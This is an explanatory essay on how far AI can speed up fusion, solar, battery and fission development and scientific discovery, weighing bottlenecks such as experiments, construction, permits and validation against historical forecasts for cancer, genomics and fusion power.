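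The magnets need a superconducting tape that manufacturers took decades to learn to make in long lengths. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on CFS's own website, that the magnets were the early reviewers' main worry. CFS tested a large prototype in 2021 and had tested 13 of the main production magnets by August 2026. SPARC needs 18 of them, according to Fortune (2026).

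AI is helping CFS prepare for SPARC's first experiments. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes TORAX, a fast plasma simulator that lets CFS rehearse millions of runs before it switches SPARC on. Google DeepMind's software also searches for the settings that produce the most energy, and is learning to spread the exhaust heat so it does not damage the walls. A CFS manager says TORAX saved "countless hours", but neither company gives a figure for the effect on SPARC's schedule. Google has also invested in CFS.

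The schedule depends mostly on making and assembling parts. According to *Our Fusion Future* (Mumgaard, 2025), CFS began building SPARC in 2021 and had finished 60% by July 2025. A year later Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive, said it was about 80% complete. At that rate CFS would finish in mid-2027, the later end of its current estimate. In January it had still expected to be nearly done by the end of 2026. Even if AI had instantly done all the work before construction, about six of the nine years from the company's founding to SPARC's completion would remain.

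The table shows where the best-known projects stand. The dates come from Kaufman and, for ARC, from Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026).

| Machine | Status in 2026 | What mainly holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, US | Net fusion energy since 2022 | Lasers that use far more electricity than the light they deliver |
| SPARC, US | About 80% built; net energy planned for 2027 | Making and assembling parts |
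| ARC, a planned 400 MW power station, US | Seeking permits; operation planned for the early 2030s | SPARC's results, permits and suppliers |
| ITER, France | Under construction; completion planned for the mid to late 2030s | Faulty parts and coordination among many governments |

Physics is still a risk. Shankland argues that SPARC has plenty of margin because CFS designed it for a Q above 10, but no tokamak has yet held a plasma that mostly heats itself. AI could help a lot by finding good settings and avoiding plasma collapses.

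Materials may cause longer delays. Neutrons gradually weaken the steel around the plasma, and engineers have to expose samples for years to find out how fast. A power station must also make its own tritium from lithium, which nobody has done at the necessary scale. A station producing a gigawatt of fusion heat for a year would burn about 56 kg of tritium, roughly twice the world's civilian supply. AI can suggest better steels and lithium systems, but engineers will still have to test them.

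Manufacturing faults caused much of ITER's recent delay. In 2022 engineers found that large sections of its vacuum vessel did not fit together properly and that some cooling pipes had cracked. Better inspection software might have caught these faults sooner, but workers would still have had to fix them.

Licensing has delayed fusion less, at least in the United States, where the nuclear regulator decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like conventional reactors. ARC is already in permitting, according to Fusion Energy Base. Its design is well ahead of its construction. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. But engineers cannot be sure of the design until SPARC has run, a serial dependence that extra thinking would not remove.

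Other companies promise electricity sooner. Helion Energy plans to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion has started to hedge on that timing. Experts disagree about when fusion will become a commercial product, according to Trabish (2026) in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*.

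### Learning rates and the example of solar

A working fusion power station could still be too expensive. Many technologies get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and the learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles:

learning rate = 1 − (new cost ÷ old cost)^(1 ÷ number of doublings)

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold. Capacity therefore doubled 16.6 times, or once every 2.9 years, and the price fell by an average of about 27% with each doubling.

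Published estimates are mostly a little lower. Our World in Data gives about 20%. In 2015 Edward Rubin and colleagues reviewed many studies and found an average of 23%, with a range from 10% to 47%. The differences, which matter over many doublings, arise because researchers choose different starting years and some count the whole solar power system instead of just the panel.

| Learning rate | Price fall over 16.6 doublings | Years for another tenfold fall, at 2.9 years per doubling | Years if doublings come twice as fast |
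|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41-fold | 30 | 15 |
| 23% | 77-fold | 26 | 13 |
| 27% | 190-fold | 21 | 11 |
| 40% | 4,800-fold | 13 | 7 |

AI could help by raising the learning rate or by making cumulative production double sooner. The history of solar gives some reason to expect a higher rate. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues studied why panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2012, and found that research was the most important cause, though larger factories mattered nearly as much after 2001. A learning curve therefore partly reflects research, and more research could lower costs without waiting for more production. The curve also partly reflects demand, because people buy more panels when the price falls.

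But new solar designs need long tests. Buyers expect panels to last 25 years or more, and a new kind of cell that works well in the laboratory may fail after two summers on a roof. Machine intelligence also has less effect on the rest of a solar farm, which is another case of the weak-link problem. If panels make up a third of the farm's cost, free panels would make it only a third cheaper.

Faster doublings require factories, land and customers. If prices keep falling 27% with each doubling of capacity, another tenfold fall would take about 160 times today's solar capacity. That is more than 300 terawatts, enough to generate over ten times the electricity the world now uses. Solar could plausibly grow very fast for some years, but it cannot repeat its past price fall without enormous new demand for power.

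The doublings have not begun for fusion. CFS wants to build thousands of power stations, according to Nuclear News. Going from one to a thousand takes ten doublings, which would cut the cost by 96% at solar's learning rate but only by 65% at a rate of 10%. Costs usually fall slowly for large plants assembled on site. American nuclear power stations even became more expensive as utilities built more of them in the 1970s and 1980s. Fusion companies could cut costs faster by making more of each plant in a factory.

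### Batteries and nuclear fission

Batteries resemble solar panels more than power stations. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2021 that the price of lithium-ion cells had fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative market size. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, sees no sign of a slowdown in new ideas and suggested in a 2026 presentation on its innovation forum that future battery inventions may be as transformative as past ones. The IEA also warns that public spending on energy research has stopped growing overall.

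AI has already shortened one kind of battery test. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues searched 224 methods of charging a cell in ten minutes for one that would not wear it out quickly. Testing them all fully would have taken more than 500 days. The search took 16 days because their software predicted each cell's lifetime from its early behaviour and chose which methods to try next. The gain of about 30-fold is much larger than most laboratory speed-ups, but the team already had lifetime data for that type of cell, which would be missing for a new chemistry.

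Nuclear fission reactors, which split heavy atoms, already work, but getting permission for them and building them takes years. NuScale, an American company, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work, about a thousand years of full-time labour for one person, preparing the application for its small reactor. AI could plausibly do much of this work. In 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports for people to check.

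Drafting is only part of the delay. NuScale applied for certification of its reactor design at the end of 2016, and the regulator granted it in January 2023. Ten months later, NuScale and its first American customers cancelled their project, largely because its expected cost had risen. Faster approval would have saved several years but would not by itself have made the reactor affordable.

Licensing also accounted for only a small part of the time it took to bring the newest reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia into operation. The owners applied for a licence for two reactors in 2008, received it in 2012, and started commercial operation of the first in 2023. An instant licence would have cut the total from about 15 years to 11. Construction took far longer than planned, partly because it began before the detailed design was complete. More thinking at the start could have helped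 with that, but the builders also had to find experienced workers and suppliers after decades of almost no reactor construction in the United States.

### What the International Energy Agency expects

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of global final energy consumption. Better control of production could also lower energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. These projections assume that companies overcome the barriers to using AI. In the IEA's survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier.

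A 3% saving is worth having, but it is far less than a century of progress in a decade. The estimate covers only known uses of AI, so it leaves out whatever a much more capable AI might invent. It is better evidence about how slowly companies adopt useful software than about the limits of new energy technology.

Robert Gross and colleagues found in 2018 that energy technologies and related products took between about 20 and 70 years to go from invention to widespread use. In its 2021 plan for reaching net-zero emissions, the IEA assumed that important new technologies would go from first prototype to market about 20% faster than the fastest past examples, and 40% faster than solar panels did. Many people considered the plan extremely ambitious, yet the speed-up it assumed was nowhere near tenfold. The IEA wrote it before the recent advances in AI, though, and the past record includes long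 periods when nobody wanted to pay for the technology.

AI companies have started to pay for some new energy technology because they need electricity for their data centres. Spencer and Singh report in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that data-centre companies' agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. One data-centre operator has also ordered the largest battery project yet. Early customers like these can help a technology begin its first doublings in deployment, although Spencer and Singh do not expect the first of the small reactors until around 2030.

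### Whether AI could build much faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to eventually speed up construction as well as research. Robots that could do nearly all skilled physical work could make more robots, which could build more factories and power stations. Human labour would no longer limit growth, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. They calculate that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now.

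The energy needed to make solar panels would not rule out rapid growth. A panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make. If all of that energy went into making more panels, solar capacity could double about every eight months. People can also build quickly when they have enough money. The IEA finds that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, doubling in less than a year with mostly human builders.

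But the companies that own these data centres have some of the best AI and the largest budgets in the world, and they still have to wait for electricity. The IEA's earlier report *Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2025) estimated that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

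Many American data-centre developers now plan to generate their own electricity from gas. Only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building, according to the IEA. To be reliable, they need 30% to 70% more generating equipment than their demand alone would require, and gas turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025.

Robots could relieve some of these shortages by building turbine and transformer factories. AI can also help existing transmission lines carry more power by tracking how much they can safely carry from hour to hour. Spencer and Singh (2025) estimated that such methods could free up to 175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide without new lines.

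Faster design and construction would not necessarily speed up permits. The developers of SunZia, a power line between New Mexico and Arizona, applied for federal approval in 2008 and began construction in 2023. They expected to finish building in less than three years, so even instant construction would have saved only a small part of the total time. AI could write the environmental studies much faster, but opponents could use it to write objections faster too, and officials and judges would still have to settle any disputes.

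China installed about 93 GW of solar power in May 2025, nearly twice as much as the United States installed in all of 2024. The month was unusual because developers were rushing to finish before a change in electricity pricing, but they used ordinary panels and human workers. This suggests that countries with slow approvals could build much faster well before capable robots arrive.

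## When ideas outrun the capacity to test them

AI now helps many scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, much as AI companies can plan data centres faster than utilities can connect them to the grid. Because untested hypotheses pile up, individual scientists could get much more done while science as a whole speeds up only a little.

### What scientists report

The most direct evidence is a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by a team from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI saved these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of the time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

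The saving is smaller than it first appears. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the average covers only scientists who reported a net saving. Even they work only about 1.2 times as fast, doing 40 hours of work in 33. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. If that quarter comes out of the seven hours, about five are left.

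With 637 answers, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between 41% and 25%. But Hall points out that the team recruited people through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. People also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging the time they save.

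A growing backlog also says little about the pace of discovery. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by twelve a month instead of two, but the laboratory still tests eight. What matters is

discoveries = hypotheses tested × share that turn out to be right

A longer list of hypotheses therefore helps only if the laboratory chooses better from it. If one tested hypothesis in ten is right today, perfect choices would produce ten times as many discoveries from the same number of tests. The survey did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, but Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

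In the survey, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, and in the physical sciences and engineering the figure was closer to a third.

Records of how scientists use AI don't depend on scientists' memories, which can be faulty. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that collecting data takes up 29% of research time but only about 12% of sessions. Writing takes up 16% of research time and 32% of sessions in the general Claude app. Scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks that AI is least able to do, which include most physical work.

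One of the study's lead authors was Benjamin Jones, whose model of research budgets also stresses the range of tasks AI can do. In the study's scenarios, AI with today's abilities roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, the fields with the least laboratory work. Automating every non-physical step raises output in those fields by up to 15 or 16 times. These figures depend on the economists' assumptions.

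*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the study covers academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, who probably like AI more than most of their colleagues do.

### Mathematics, where testing is also cheap

Mathematicians can test many ideas without a laboratory. If they write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. An AI can therefore try an argument, find out quickly whether it works, and try another.

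On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean community certified it the next day (Lean community, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

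Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is roughly a hundred years of non-stop work by one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

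Both results show very high returns to intelligence. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years and needed no equipment, so almost nothing but better thinking could help. Thousands of agents could explore different routes to the Navier–Stokes proof at the same time because none had to wait for an instrument. The results also undermine the objection that AI can only rearrange what people already know. Anyone who doubts Amodei's forecast now has to rely more on the other obstacles, such as slow experiments and trials.

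But neither proof needed a new measurement of the physical world. The Navier–Stokes result is about the equations. A real fluid is made of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed. An engineer who wants to know how a new wing behaves in flight still has to test it. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy guesses that AI could handle 90% of what slows down pure mathematics but only 30% of what slows down commercial aviation. Even infinitely fast AI would then make mathematics ten times as fast and aviation only 1.4 times as fast. The percentages are illustrative, but the difference between the two fields is surely large.

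Duraisamy also expects AI to do best where success is clearly defined and easy to recognise. Mathematicians have agreed since 1859 on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and they can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid. In turbulence research, he writes, even the goal is unclear. Drug developers have a clear goal but must wait years to find out whether they have reached it.

Even in mathematics, a backlog of results to assess has begun to form. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, which a computer can check, but the others may contain errors,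 and people still have to work out which results are important. Thang Luong, a researcher quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), calls this problem "proof indigestion".

AI may also be able to help people absorb new results. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need 590 days to get through the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A version that appeared five days after its release has 76,000 lines, which the same person could read in under three days. Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A shorter proof is a better starting point for understanding why the theorem is true, though reading every line does not guarantee that understanding.

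### What stays scarce when thinking is abundant

Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States makes the generous assumption that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that needs only a computer. He argues that four other things would then limit science. The table separates the parts of each that AI could plausibly make cheaper from the parts that would remain.

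| Scarce resource | What it decides | What AI could make cheaper | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which questions get attention | Ranking proposals by cost and likely value | Choosing between conflicting aims |
| Physical access | Which ideas anyone can test | Scheduling and operating equipment | Limited instruments, samples and patients |
| Validation | Which claims the evidence supports | Checking data and calculations | Measurements that nobody has made |
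| Institutional choice | Whether to act on a claim, and who answers for it | Preparing the case for and against | Someone who accepts responsibility |

DeBardeleben gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but has enough instrument time to measure only two. If the agents had proposed a million compositions, the laboratory could still have measured only two, although those two might have been better.

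He raises a serious objection to his own argument. Selection and validation both involve reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier as well. He replies that some tasks depend on things reasoning cannot supply. A model cannot use a measurement that nobody has taken, and only an institution can provide authority and public legitimacy.

This is a good answer for physical access and institutional choice, but it concedes much of the case for selection and validation. Once AI can rank experiments and check analyses well, selection is limited mostly by the authority to choose between aims, and validation mostly by the need for new measurements. DeBardeleben's four scarcities then reduce to physical access and institutional choice. Institutional choice need not be very slow either, since a responsible official with a well-prepared case might decide in an afternoon. DeBardeleben suggests letting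 agents do low-risk work on their own and separately reviewing what enters the scientific record. His employer runs the kind of facilities that his argument makes more valuable.

AI is not yet good at choosing which ideas to pursue. In one test that DeBardeleben cites, the best automatic method for ranking hypotheses was far from reliable. In another, a system generated new concepts for up to 2,000 rounds, but after a few hundred rounds the new concepts took it no further from its starting point. The physicist Matthew Schwartz reports in *Claude-shaped science* (2026) that when Claude linked his calculations to ecology, genetics and other fields, the links were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. Better models may well improve on this, because choosing ideas is partly a reasoning problem.

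Physical access is harder to expand, and AI could make some shortages worse. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that AI may find treatments suited to ever smaller groups of patients, which would leave fewer eligible people for each trial to recruit. AI could also make hypotheses so easy to produce that they pile up waiting for laboratory tests, unless somebody pays for more testing.

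Some funders have started to pay for more testing. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses they develop with its AI. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of automated laboratories. However, automated laboratories suit only some kinds of experiment, and they don't make cells grow faster.

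### Whether AI could slow science down

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a more pessimistic argument. They begin with what they call the production-progress paradox: the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. For example, when Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries, the scientists rated those of the 1980s about as highly as those of earlier decades. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity has fallen.

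Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growing number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so when a field publishes more, they tend to rely on work that is already famous and overlook unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects over ones that might produce a single important paper after years of work. AI that makes papers easier to produce would make both problems worse. They compare using AI this way to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

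They also expect AI to spread errors. They found that even before generative AI, mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review found that none of the more than 400 papers using AI to diagnose COVID-19 had produced a clinically useful tool. Many scientists have little training in software, and peer reviewers rarely look at the code.

Finally, they worry that accurate predictions could keep bad theories in use for longer. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well, because they kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to correct the errors. Better predictions alone would not have led them to put the Sun at the centre.

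Astronomy's shift to a Sun-centred model needed a new instrument as well as a new theory. Copernicus's own version still used epicycles, and observations did much to settle the matter. Galileo discovered through a telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which the old model could not explain. AI might propose a new theory, but somebody would still have to build the instruments to test it.

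The argument about attention assumes that people do most of the reading. An AI that reads every paper could find useful ideas in papers that busy scientists would never open. But it could also keep recommending the most-cited papers, as Narayanan and Kapoor think Google Scholar already does. The outcome depends largely on how developers design these tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI can both write and check papers and code, and that it could prevent a great deal of wasted work if journals and funders rewarded people for finding mistakes.

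Their argument applies less directly to Amodei's medical forecasts. A useless drug will fail a well-run Phase III trial no matter how many weak papers support it, and doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Poor understanding still matters earlier in drug development, because a misleading theory of a disease can lead companies to pursue the wrong drug target for years.

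*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reviews at least five ways to measure research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together, which matters when judging claims about AI's benefits. The measures that rise with AI use are the ones universities find easiest to count. Scientists seem to have doubts too. In a 2025 survey cited in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, from Issues in Science and Technology, 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought the tools would improve the quality of their work.

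### Whether AI narrows research

The largest study of this question covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

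To measure the range of topics, the team represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers were spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. Scientists who followed up on AI research also engaged 22% less with one another's work.

The abstract's claim that AI "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study goes further than this comparison supports. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could cluster together without narrowing science as a whole, provided other scientists carried on as before. The overall range narrows only if AI draws people away from other topics. This may be happening, since *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns that scholars may choose topics because they offer a chance to use AI, but comparing two groups of papers cannot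 show whether it is.

Most of the data also come from older kinds of AI, and Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, most scientists said AI had made research in their field broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, that papers using AI tend to be more novel, both in what they study and in how they combine existing ideas, although this depends on how scientists use the AI. This is compatible with the narrowing, because if fifty teams each apply a new method to the same large dataset, every paper may contain something new even though together they cover a small range of topics.

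More capable AI might also have the opposite effect from weaker AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills the gaps between things scientists already know. Weak or moderate AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists stay there. They venture further out only when AI becomes good enough. If Gans is right, papers from the past few decades are a poor guide to what powerful AI would do, but nobody has measured where the threshold lies.

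Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. New data on neglected topics should therefore attract more AI research. Google DeepMind wants public funders to pay for new open datasets and asks whether AI agents could help choose the most valuable ones. To build a dataset on a neglected disease, researchers would still have to find patients, collect samples and record what happens to the patients.

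## Past predictions and what forecasters expect now

Campaigners, politicians and scientists have previously set dates for curing cancer, turning genetics into medicine and building fusion power stations. People remember these forecasts partly because they failed, so they are a poor guide to how often such forecasts fail. They are more useful for showing which steps were slow and whether better thinking would have helped.

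### Curing cancer by 1976

In December 1969 American campaigners bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who believed a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put people on the Moon. The campaigners proposed a deadline of 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Nixon took up the cause in January 1971, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act, which greatly expanded research funding.

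The age-adjusted US cancer death rate had risen slightly by 1976. It peaked in 1991 at about 8% above its 1971 level and has since fallen by 34%, according to American Cancer Society figures quoted by Shimabukuro (2026). It is now roughly 30% lower than when the campaign began half a century ago. The decline since 1991 has averaged about 1.3% a year, although it has sped up over time. Amodei assumed 2% a year, but at 1.3% the 95% reduction he forecasts would take about 230 years.

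The slow step was understanding cancer. Engineers knew the physics of rockets before anyone went to the Moon, but in 1971 nobody knew which genes drive human tumours, and much of the early effort went into looking for cancer viruses. Researchers found the first mutated human cancer gene in 1982. Regulators approved imatinib, a pill that blocks the faulty protein behind one type of leukaemia, in 2001. Much of the fall in cancer deaths came from people giving up smoking, which scientists had linked to lung cancer in the 1950s.

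Cancer researchers needed ways to copy and read DNA, as well as the understanding that Amodei could fairly say AI would supply. Biologists only developed those methods during the 1970s.

### Turning the genome into medicine

In June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome and predicted that it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years, the first treatments about five years after that, and "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years.

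The cost of reading a genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to around $500 in 2022, or nearly 200,000-fold. Medicine changed much more slowly. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues checked 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease against the health records of about 19,000 women. The variants did not improve predictions of who would fall ill, and asking about family history worked better.

The slow step here was working out what the genetic variants do. Most common diseases involve hundreds of them, each with a tiny effect, and many lie outside genes. Even a clear finding took years to become a drug. In 2003 researchers linked the gene PCSK9 to very high cholesterol, and in 2015 regulators approved the first drugs that block its protein.

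Collins was partly right, since doctors now choose many cancer drugs by the mutations in a patient's tumour. But annual drug approvals only about doubled while DNA sequencing became almost free. This is probably the closest parallel to the present forecast for AI, though an imperfect one, because somebody still has to interpret sequencing data, and AI might do that.

### Dates for fusion power

Fusion forecasts have a longer record of missed dates.

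| Made in | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, the physicist chairing a UN conference: a method for controlled fusion energy within two decades | 1975 | No machine came close |
| 1976 | US government plan: a demonstration reactor, with the date depending on the budget | 1990–2005 | Congress never provided the money |
| 1980 | US law: a demonstration plant by the turn of the century | 2000 | Nobody built one |
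| 2006 | ITER's partners: first plasma in ten years | 2016 | Still under construction |
| 2009 | National Ignition Facility: ignition within about three years | 2012 | Achieved in December 2022 |

Physics limited progress in fusion at first, because plasmas leaked heat much faster than theorists expected. Physicists then improved the main measure of performance about ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. The next machine had to be far larger, so money and construction became the main constraints.

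The 1976 plan deserves more credit than the others because its planners published a date for each level of funding except the lowest, at which they expected fusion power never to arrive. Congress provided little funding, so the plan was never tested. Amodei's forecast could also go untested, because its timeline begins only when powerful AI arrives.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has a better record so far. In 2018 its founders aimed for net energy in 2025 and a power station within 15 years. The net energy target has slipped to 2027, but the company still plans a power station for the early 2030s.

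### Forecasts that were too slow

Some progress has come sooner than experts expected. In 2018, the best program in the regular contest for predicting protein shapes scored about 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. Two years later, AlphaFold scored 87. Janet Thornton, who had studied protein structure for decades, said she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime.

AI itself has also beaten most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

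The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. The top quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and the bottom quarter 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). AI did it in 2026, with the proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. One event cannot prove a 30% forecast wrong, but few of the experts can have expected it within about a year.

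Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and runs its sister company Isomorphic Labs, said in 2025 that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported in January that he now expected this by the end of 2026. He later said he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, according to Quartz (2026). In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its first drugs as moving towards trials.

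This is a small sample, but it fits the older cases. Recent forecasters underestimated AI on problems that need only a computer, while the predictions that missed their dates depended on experiments, patients or large machines. Medical campaigns can meet ambitious deadlines when the right tool already exists. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years, using a vaccine that had existed since the 18th century. The last natural case occurred in October 1977.

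### What Hassabis and Amodei promise

Hassabis makes the broadest medical forecast. When an interviewer asked in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he replied that it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so" (Business Today, 2025). *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), an interview from June 2026, introduces him as believing that AI will help to cure every disease within a decade. The deadline has therefore moved back by about a year, but fourteen months is too short a period to draw much from that.

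His reasons are mostly about drug design. He told CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that he believes moving drug discovery from wet labs to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". Neither gain would shorten clinical trials, which take up most of those ten years.

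Amodei has repeated his forecast too. In September he predicted that AI could help to cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). In a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he said that AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved problems in less than ten years (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*, 2026). He has not yet pushed the forecast back, since the new dates match the earliest case in his 2024 essay, in which powerful AI arrives in 2026 and the results follow by 2031 to 2036.

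In 2026 Amodei wrote on social media that most people now find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Transformer, which quotes the post, also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in September 2025 that with 10 gigawatts of computing, AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer. AI data centres now have an estimated 30 gigawatts, but only a small part of that computing goes into cancer research.

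The admission is about results so far. Amodei still stands by the forecast, which by its own terms could not have come true yet. Promises can still do damage before they are due. The investor Jory Bell told Transformer that companies promising to cure all disease may be "poisoning the well" for other uses of AI in biology.

### The AI Futures Project and its critics

The AI Futures Project forecasts when very capable AI will arrive, but does not give dates for cures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

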